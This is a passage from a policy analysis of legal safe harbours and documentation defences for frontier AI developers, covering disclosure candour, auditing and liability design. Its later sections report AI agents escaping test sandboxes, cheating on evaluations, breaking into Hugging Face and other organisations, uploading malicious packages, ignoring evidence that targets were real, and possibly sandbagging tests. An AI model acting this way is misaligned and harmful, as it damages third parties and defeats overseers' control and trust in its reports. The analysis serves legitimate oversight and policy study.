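| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages | Only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees; smaller ones have simpler duties |

Utah's condition covers companies that have a good programme but ignore a warning. Iowa treats a programme as large enough if the company spends at least as much on it as the maximum probable loss the company most recently estimated. That ties the defence to real spending, but because the company makes the estimate, it could choose optimistic assumptions to spend less and still qualify.

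No published study appears to have measured whether these laws improved security or reduced breaches, and no company appears to have won a reported decision on the Ohio defence. Many data breach lawsuits end early because the court finds that the claimants have not suffered a sufficient injury or because the parties settle, so a company seldom has to prove that its programme conformed to a framework. The defence might still improve a company's bargaining position in a settlement, but settlements rarely show whether it did.

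Measuring the effect on security would be difficult too. A national company that improves its programme to qualify in Ohio also protects its customers in Indiana, so comparing the two states would understate the benefit. Better monitoring can also lead a company to discover and report breaches that it would otherwise have missed. Ohio's law has lasted eight years and other states have imitated it, which is evidence that it is politically attractive but not that it improves security.

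### What separated the better results from the worse

Results were better where a company had to find and correct a specific problem. The EPA's policy required this, and many of the companies that used it improved. In employment cases, judges often accepted an employer's general policy without asking whether it had worked for the employee who sued, and employers could win with procedures that their staff were afraid to use.

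Outside scrutiny made a difference in both fields. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when they were closely inspected, and employers lost the benefit of a bad policy when a judge examined it. The medical device cases and the PIP breast implant scandal also fit this pattern. The inspection evidence is stronger because it concerns how facilities behaved, whereas the study of judges measures who won.

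The size and type of the reward also mattered. Keeping audit documents out of court was associated with less pollution, while complete immunity undid much of that gain. This supports both the argument that fear of disclosure discourages companies from looking for problems and the objection that too much protection makes them careless. The study measured emissions, not compensation, so it does not settle how a privilege would affect injured people, who might need the documents to prove their claims.

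Companies also responded differently to the same offer. Those with clean records or a high risk of lawsuits tended to do more, and a voluntary reward had the least effect on companies that had little to fear or a history of breaking the rules. In securities law, a mandate worked better on the companies that had done less voluntarily.

### How closely these fields resemble AI development

| Field | Main similarity to frontier AI | Main difference |
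|---|---|---|
| Employment | A broad legal duty, with procedures that companies design themselves | Researchers can check outcomes against decades of workforce data |
| Environment | Companies know more than regulators, and outsiders suffer the harm | Thousands of facilities, with frequent violations that inspectors can often measure |
| Securities | Published statements about uncertain future risks | The readers are the investors who may lose money, and they can sell their shares |
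| Cybersecurity | Open-ended frameworks and attackers who adapt | The company is usually the target of the attack, not the maker of the tool that carries it out |

Environmental law is probably the closest guide to whether protection encourages companies to look for problems, because an AI developer deciding whether to test for dangerous behaviour is in much the same position as a factory deciding whether to test for leaks. The comparison is weakest for catastrophes, because the EPA's policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. Its record therefore offers no support for the immunity for catastrophes proposed in Illinois SB 3444.

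The employment studies are more useful for predicting how judges and regulators will read a safety framework. These officials will often lack the time or expertise to examine a developer's tests, and an impressive list of committees and procedures may persuade them, as similar lists persuaded judges in discrimination cases. The risk of this is probably greater with AI, because evaluations are harder to understand than a grievance procedure.

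Securities law already applies to AI developers that sell shares to the public. Its 1995 protection for forecasts that come with sufficient warnings excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not have relied on it for the warnings about catastrophic risk in its registration statement. The company might have relied on an older doctrine developed by judges, which offers similar protection. Investors can use such warnings to judge possible losses and sell their shares, but someone living near the site of an AI-assisted attack cannot protect themselves that way.

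The cybersecurity laws look most like the AI defences in Texas and in Colorado's original act, but they offer the least evidence. Even good data from these fields would not fully show how such defences work for AI. Guerrero and Innes could compare 93 industries in fifty states over 15 years. A similar study of frontier AI would be hard because there are only a handful of developers, and they release the same models everywhere. Researchers will probably have to judge AI's documentation defences by examining individual documents and incidents.

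## How candid AI developers' required documents have been

A company can fail to publish a required document, publish a vague one or publish a false one. The best evidence on missing documents comes from New York City's law on hiring software. Researchers have studied vagueness by scoring what AI companies disclose and by comparing successive versions of their safety frameworks. This year, AI models broke into outside organisations during tests, so some of what developers had written about that danger can now be checked.

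### Missing audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor tests it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer can comply even if the published results show severe bias.

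For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and looked for the required audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

That does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score 60% of the weight in each decision therefore needs an audit, but one that gives the same program's score 40% and an interview 60% does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the software, and applicants cannot see how it decided. An employer with nothing on its website might also use no such software, have emailed its notices, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. The study calls this lack of posted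 documents "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish audits. The fine for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more, and no federal safe harbour protected employers that published them. The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, and American regulators traditionally treat anything lower as a possible sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

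The city waited for complaints before it investigated, and the researchers knew of none. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

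This suggests that some of the silence did conceal violations, though 32 companies are too few to show how many. DiNapoli noted in an announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Better handling of complaints will help only if applicants know they have grounds to complain.

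Frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem for safety frameworks because they base the duty to publish one on a developer's computing power and revenue. The problem remains for incident reports, since a developer that reports nothing may have had no incident, or may have had one that it thinks the law does not cover.

### Disclosure without enough detail

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data or explains how it tests for risks. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers gathered information on the other six.

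The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies that had never taken part. Companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 also did worse on the new indicators. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies had stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported how much computing power and energy went into training its model in its 2024 disclosures but not in 2025.

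IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Commercial secrecy cannot fully explain a gap that wide, since IBM sells AI models too.

Companies often published many test results but too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A company could therefore publish a transparency report full of impressive figures that outsiders cannot interpret.

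Signatories of the EU code of practice scored slightly higher on the index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code improves transparency. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, and Mistral, which signed the whole code, finished in the bottom three. Many of the documents the code requires go to the AI Office, not the public, so the index cannot measure how candid they are.

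### Commitments that change without notice

A framework can also become vaguer after publication. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Neither requires the developer to list every commitment it has weakened.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks and checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own explanation. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what triggers a commitment, how binding it is or what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Eight revisions came with an explanation and contained 392 material changes:

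- the developer clearly announced 140
- it mentioned the general subject of another 134, but not what had changed or in which direction
- it did not mention the remaining 118

Developers failed to disclose between 30% and 64% of the changes, depending on how much detail a reader can fairly expect. xAI gave no explanation for four further revisions. Anthropic published marked-up versions showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

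Google DeepMind's framework originally set one danger threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". When it announced the revised version, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but this threshold now refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. Under the old wording, an outsider could have argued that a model that doubled the pace of research had crossed the threshold. The new wording gives Google DeepMind much more room to disagree.

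Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and developers were less likely to announce these changes clearly than they were when strengthening commitments. When 173 new commitments are also counted, weaker commitments account for just under half of all changes, so frameworks are not simply shrinking.

The measurements also depend on judgement. Zhu used Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study, to help classify the changes, and no second person independently checked the classifications. Other Claude models produced similar overall rates, but their classifications often differed on whether an announcement was clear or only partial. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the stricter figure fell from 64% to 49%. The examples are more reliable than the percentages because anyone can check them by comparing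 the two texts.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Vague wording has already helped a developer answer an accusation under SB 53. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, without the safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. A developer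 is in a much stronger position if it can clarify a promise when it releases the model than if it is held to the original words.

### What OpenAI wrote before the Hugging Face attack

No published analysis appears to compare OpenAI's earlier documents with the July attack on Hugging Face, but a rough comparison is possible. The most relevant document is the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards. In a preview version published before the attack, OpenAI rated the strongest model, Sol, "High" for cybersecurity risk but not "Critical", the top level. It wrote that in testing the models had been unable to carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against well-defended targets.

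Within weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without human direction. The attack doesn't prove the statement false. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a different model, built only for internal research, drove most of it. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. The system card also reported the models' results on particular tests, and a model that fails those tests can later succeed with more time or help from other agents.

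The card was more misleading about the danger OpenAI was creating. It described safeguards for models that customers would use, but OpenAI did not apply the same safeguards in the tests that led to the attack. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Even if the card was accurate about the released product, readers could learn little from it about the risk of testing an unreleased model.

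The non-profit METR (2026), an outside evaluator of AI models, had already noticed one of the causes. It reported on 26 June that Sol had cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure the model's abilities. METR tried to estimate the length of the tasks Sol could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. After discarding the attempts that involved cheating, it estimated 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. It still judged, based partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

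Cheating later turned out to be central to the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. METR had reported the cheating candidly but had mainly tested what Sol could do, not how it would behave when it was stuck. An honest document can therefore contain a warning sign that its readers, and perhaps its authors, do not connect to the eventual harm.

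California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI more directly of dishonesty, alleging that the company did not disclose incidents of lost control. The court has not yet ruled on that claim.

### Anthropic's comparison with its own records

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A later search found a fourth incident.

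In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. One model had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another had recklessly searched for users' credentials. The cards had identified the right kind of problem but not how serious it could become. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

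Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the incidents. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. The evidence for that belief was largely Claude's own written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 with clearer signs that its targets were real. The model kept attacking in most of these tests and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss inconvenient evidence, and regretted making such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

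The July account appears to have been an honest mistake by a company trying to disclose quickly. It shows a source of error that is rare in ordinary compliance records such as factory emissions logs, which are not written by the thing they measure. An AI developer that relies on a model's account of its own motives can publish a false explanation in good faith, and an auditor who reads the same account may repeat the error.

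### How the authorities found out

The main events at OpenAI show how long warning signs existed before anyone outside could act on them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, along with forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff decide the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing |
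| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack itself, discloses it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' role |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and makes its role public |

The account of the June alert comes from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, the company failed to pass information between its own teams well before the question of telling the authorities arose.

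At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED explains that the law excludes incidents during safety evaluations. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

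Developers must send risk summaries for the models they use internally to the same office, but these summaries are confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI had warned the state about the kind of model that led the attack.

Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may have heard sooner. The Commission later sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

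Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and within two days found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR. Neither the victims nor the authorities could have reported these incidents, because only Anthropic had the evidence and it had not yet examined it.

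A public body found one incident itself, without having to wait for a developer to recognise the problem and disclose it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of its own tests, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no incidents, and Meta later disclosed one. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. As with New York's missing audits, outsiders could not tell from a developer's silence whether there was anything to disclose.

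Even the outside review of the Hugging Face attack was limited. OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' behaviour, but confined them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their report could be entirely accurate and still omit the May warnings and the decision to keep testing, the facts a court would most want to examine.

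### A baseline with little legal protection

Advocates of legal protection can fairly object that companies produced nearly all these records without it. New York employers had no safe harbour, SB 53 grants no immunity, and the EU code offers only modest benefits. The evidence is therefore a baseline for candour under little or no protection, and it cannot show how candid companies would be if disclosure carried less legal risk.

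The baseline helps show which failures legal protection might fix. New York is the most promising case, because employers with bad audits risked more by publishing them than by withholding them. Protecting audits from use in court might persuade some employers to publish, but it would not affect those that decide the law does not cover their software.

Legal risk explains much less of the delay over the test incidents. OpenAI's leaders had not recognised the pattern and Anthropic had not found its incidents, so neither could have disclosed them. Immunity for whatever they reported would not by itself have changed that. A reward for regularly searching test records might have, since Anthropic found its first three incidents quickly once it looked.

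Zhu's data offer little support so far for the argument that legal exposure makes frameworks vaguer. The share of changes that weakened existing commitments was 78% in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. There were too few revisions in each period to rule the effect out, and developers may have started preparing for the law before it took effect in January.

Both companies published damaging facts without immunity. OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen warning signs in May, and Anthropic released the full record of Mythos 5's attack. But OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had revealed the attack, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Their openness came after an incident had become public, so it doesn't show whether they would volunteer one that nobody else knew about.

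If developers' incident reports become noticeably less detailed now that California has used OpenAI's in court, the case for protecting candid disclosure will be stronger than it is on current evidence.

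## Setting the conditions for protection

A documentation defence encourages real testing only if testing ends up costing the company less than paperwork. The example below shows how much this depends on the wording of the defence. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

### An illustrative calculation

A developer is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of containing a hidden defect, which would cause $1 billion of harm. Real testing costs $20 million and finds the defect 80% of the time, after which the developer spends $30 million on a repair. Repairs happen in 8% of cases and add $2.4 million on average, which brings the average cost of testing to $22.4 million. The developer could instead spend $1 million on a paper-only file, which describes testing that nobody did and so cannot find the defect.

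Testing cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 2% and the expected harm from $100 million to $20 million. Including the developer's own spending, the total cost to society is $101 million with the paper-only file and $42.4 million with testing.

The developer considers only the damages it will have to pay. Suppose that after an accident, claimants win 20% of cases against a paper-only file, which gives them little evidence, and 90% against a detailed file, which shows what dangers the developer knew about. The developer expects to pay $20 million in damages with the paper-only file and $18 million with testing.

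| Rule | Developer's expected cost, paper-only file | Developer's expected cost, real testing | Saving from choosing paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $21 million | $40.4 million | $19.4 million |
| Protection for any file | $1 million | $22.4 million | $21.4 million |
| Protection only for real testing | $21 million | $22.4 million | $1.4 million |

The paper-only file is cheaper under all three rules. Protecting any file increases its cost advantage, while a rule that protects only real testing removes most of it. Under that rule, testing becomes cheaper once claimants beat paper-only files in more than 21.4% of cases, so the outcome depends partly on how courts treat companies that don't qualify for protection.

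It also depends on the 90% figure, which favours the advocates of protection. A developer that tested thoroughly and missed an obscure defect should often win a negligence case. If claimants beat thorough testers only 20% of the time, testing would cost $26.4 million without protection, and protection would save a careful developer $4 million instead of $18 million. Anyone proposing a documentation defence should therefore have evidence that courts hold detailed records against the developers that keep them.

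If claimants win only 10% of cases against paper-only files, such a file costs the developer $11 million, which is $11.4 million less than testing with protection. Audit penalties could make up the difference. If audits catch half of all paper-only files, the penalty has to exceed $22.8 million, because the developer would pay it only half the time.

Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which would add only $500,000 to the expected cost of the paper-only file. The attorney general might win a larger penalty by treating each broken promise as a separate violation. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover reaches $22.8 million for a company with a turnover of $760 million, though the Commission would have to choose a fine near the maximum. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a draft federal bill from Representatives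 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have made developers liable for up to $1 million a day. At that maximum, the penalty would reach the necessary amount in 23 days.

### Liability and regulation together

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, set out the general form of this problem in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his model, a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *h*. Society wants the company to minimise *x + p(x)h*, but the company minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that it faces a successful claim and *y* is the value of its assets.

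If *q* is below 100%, or the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company takes too little care. The two problems have the same effect, so a developer with $500 million in assets and a 20% chance of losing in court will behave like a richer one with a 10% chance of paying the full $1 billion.

Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. Shavell found that combining regulation with liability is usually best. The standard forces a minimum of care from companies that would otherwise take little, and the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies take more care than it requires.

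In his numerical example, each company might cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the regulator can lower the standard to $70, because most of them will spend more than that anyway. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, liability no longer makes any company exceed the standard, and the best standard is $86.12 again.

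A legislature that grants immunity for meeting a standard removes the pressure to exceed it, so it needs a stricter standard to compensate. Shavell observed that meeting regulatory requirements does not generally make a company immune from liability, and thought this broadly consistent with his theory. The model also lends some support to protection, because immunity gives up little deterrence if lawsuits are very unlikely to succeed or the harm would far exceed what the company could pay. Immunity would still deprive injured people of whatever the company could have paid.

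The basic model makes two assumptions that fit frontier AI badly. It assumes that each company knows how much harm it might cause, whereas an AI developer has to test to find out. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the standard of care directly, but a company that complies only on paper can appear to meet the standard while spending almost nothing on care.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists administrative cost among the factors that should decide between liability and regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, develops the point by observing that regulators check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts examine them only after harm. For 100 models like the one in the example, a regulator would have to check all of them, but a court would see at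 most ten. Society can therefore fund a much closer examination of each case in court. A defence that prevents this examination leaves only the regulator's less detailed check.

### What work the company must prove

The easiest condition to administer is that the company filed the right documents. A clerk can check it in an afternoon, and a small company can meet it without hiring specialists. But under this condition, the developer saves $21.4 million by not testing (second row of the table).

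Colorado's original defence instead required a company to find and fix the violation, and Texas requires the company to find it. This condition works reasonably well against a regulator, who might otherwise punish a company for a problem it had already dealt with. It doesn't work for damages claims over hidden defects. In the example, a developer whose tests find the defect repairs it, so no accident follows. The only careful developers that end up in court are those whose tests missed the defect, and they can't meet a condition that requires them to have found it.

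For damages claims, then, protection has to depend on the testing itself. The company should have to prove that its tests could reasonably have been expected to find this kind of defect, that it ran them on the model it released, and that whoever approved the release saw the results first. The company should bear this burden because it holds the records. If claimants had to prove that testing never happened, they would struggle to win against a company that kept few records.

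A legislature could make the condition for protection predictable by listing the required tests in the statute. But *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that companies optimise for whatever measure becomes a compliance target, and that standards can take years to update while AI changes within months. A model can also deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability. The paper recommends keeping the general goals fixed while the methods change, and letting auditors choose their own measures of success. It also suggests that auditors register their methods and criteria before seeing results, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark afterwards.

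Kierans and colleagues propose that companies document the trade-offs they made between risks, and why. A company can invent such reasoning, but the reasoning has to fit the company's emails, budgets and release dates from the same period, so it is harder to fake than a statement that the company takes safety seriously.

### Who verifies the work

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper acknowledges that its cost figures are rough guesses.

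| Level | Basis of the audit | What it can miss | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company tells the auditor | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Mostly direct evidence gathered over months | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Continuous access to all the company's activities | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
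| AAL-4 | Checks designed to withstand determined, well-funded cheating | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A paper-only file could pass an AAL-1 audit, since the auditor largely takes the company's word for what it did. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and it may be a sensible starting point for public reporting, but it is too weak to justify taking away an injured person's claim. An AAL-2 audit can expose careless work, selective reporting of good results and gaps between policy and practice, at least in the areas the auditor examines. In the example, it would add about $1 million to the cost of testing, so claimants would have to defeat paper-only files in 22.4% of cases, rather than 21.4%, for testing to pay off. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, so a statute that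 required either would in practice offer no protection.

The company's control over what the auditor examines matters as much as the level of the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a narrow audit can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance. OpenAI's restrictions on the outside review of the Hugging Face attack show how much such limits can exclude. The paper would let auditors widen an investigation as they learn more, and draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. A statute could likewise deny protection to any company that unreasonably refused access.

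### Who pays the verifier

*Frontier AI Auditing* supports bans on fees that depend on an audit's result, like the one in SB 315, but doubts that they are enough, because an auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees often counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist auditor might struggle to stay below such a limit.

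Many of the people best qualified to audit AI developers also own shares in them. The paper would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. It also recommends waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, although strict ones could leave too few experts. One compromise would let a recent employee of the developer work on a specific technical question under someone else's direction.

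In its June framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. Government agencies could also rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and randomly assign the better ones to developers. Random assignment may be the more useful of these ideas. If a lottery decides who gets the next job, an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing the developer, even if the developer still pays. But the lottery might assign a cybersecurity specialist to a model whose main danger is biological. The agency could avoid this by holding a separate draw for each speciality.

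A public evaluator would have no clients to please, and Anthropic thinks one could eventually replace private evaluators. For now, governments lack the staff, as the EU's small evaluation unit shows.

### Licensed private verifiers

If private firms do the checking, someone has to decide which firms qualify. Anthropic's framework proposes exploring a licensing system, but the draft federal bill the company circulated in Congress this autumn did not include one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying the bill represents the framework's proposals. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk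 to the department within 72 hours.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, included both standards and licensing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that without standards and licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

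Such competition could raise the penalty needed to deter paper-only files. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of $22.8 million is enough if audits catch half of these files, but it has to be $114 million if competition leaves audits that catch only one in ten.

Licensing alone would not guarantee good work. TÜV Rheinland was an officially approved body when it certified PIP's breast implants. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, inspect a sample of audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work.

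California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have combined private verification with a documentation defence. The attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage. Under such a scheme, a lenient certifier can leave injured people without compensation, so who appoints the certifier and who checks its work matter much more than when certification has no effect on liability.

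Auditors may want legal protection as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends targeted safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, provided that these leave no gap in liability. A statute that protected both the auditor and a developer that had passed its audit would leave such a gap, because people injured by a defect that a careless auditor missed would have nobody to sue. A legislature that protects the developer should therefore leave the auditor liable for careless work and require it to carry insurance.

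### Which claims to cover

The most cautious option is to reduce only regulatory penalties, as the EPA's audit policy does. A legislature can go slightly further and remove punitive damages, as Connecticut did in its cybersecurity law. A careful company then avoids the least predictable part of a jury's award, and injured people can still recover their full losses.

Kierans and colleagues prefer a cap on liability for developers certified by a federal body. They take the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the amount of available insurance. In return, victims should be paid quickly. The researchers acknowledge that capping what the industry pays does not limit the harm.

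Suppose certified developers in the example pay at most $300 million in damages. Their expected damages after real testing fall from $18 million to $5.4 million, and their total cost is $27.8 million. Testing then costs less than a paper-only file once claimants defeat such files in 26.8% of cases, compared with 39.4% under no protection and 21.4% under full immunity. A cap therefore provides much of the incentive to test that full immunity does, while leaving injured people with part of their claims. Capping damages for all developers would weaken that incentive, because it would reduce the cost of a paper-only file from $21 million to $7 million.

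Kierans and colleagues also argue that the nuclear cap shows how limited liability can encourage companies to adopt strict safety practices voluntarily. That doesn't follow, because American reactors need a federal licence whether or not their operators want the cap. The nuclear precedent is better evidence for linking a cap to compulsory insurance, which ensures there is money to pay victims. Nuclear operators also remain liable when inadequate security lets outsiders cause harm. An AI law could likewise exclude claims over stolen models from the cap.

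Anthropic's framework takes the strictest position on damages, stating that compliance with a federal regime should not in itself confer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. The company's draft bill apparently kept to this position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft preserves state common law on liability.

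The draft would, however, have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. Only the Commerce Department could have sought to block a model, and it would have had to prove to a federal court that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino defended a demanding test, arguing that the power to halt a model could be abused. Mowshowitz replied that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the provisions on state law.

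Drafters should deal with damages and court orders separately. Damages can compensate an injured person after an accident, but only a court order or a regulator can stop a release that is about to cause one. Even a developer with excellent documentation has a weak claim to protection from such an order, because the order concerns what the model will do next, not whether the developer was careful.

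### What ends protection

Deliberate falsehood is the easiest case for withdrawing protection. Anthropic's framework would require developers to certify every year that they had followed their safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. It would also prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements. The same conduct should end a documentation defence.

Honest mistakes are harder to write a rule for, because companies would write vaguely if any error ended protection. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' break-ins was wrong, and the company corrected it within about six weeks. A rule that punished such a correction would encourage other companies to leave their mistakes uncorrected. A drafter could adopt Illinois's exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes and require the company to correct a mistake promptly after discovering it.

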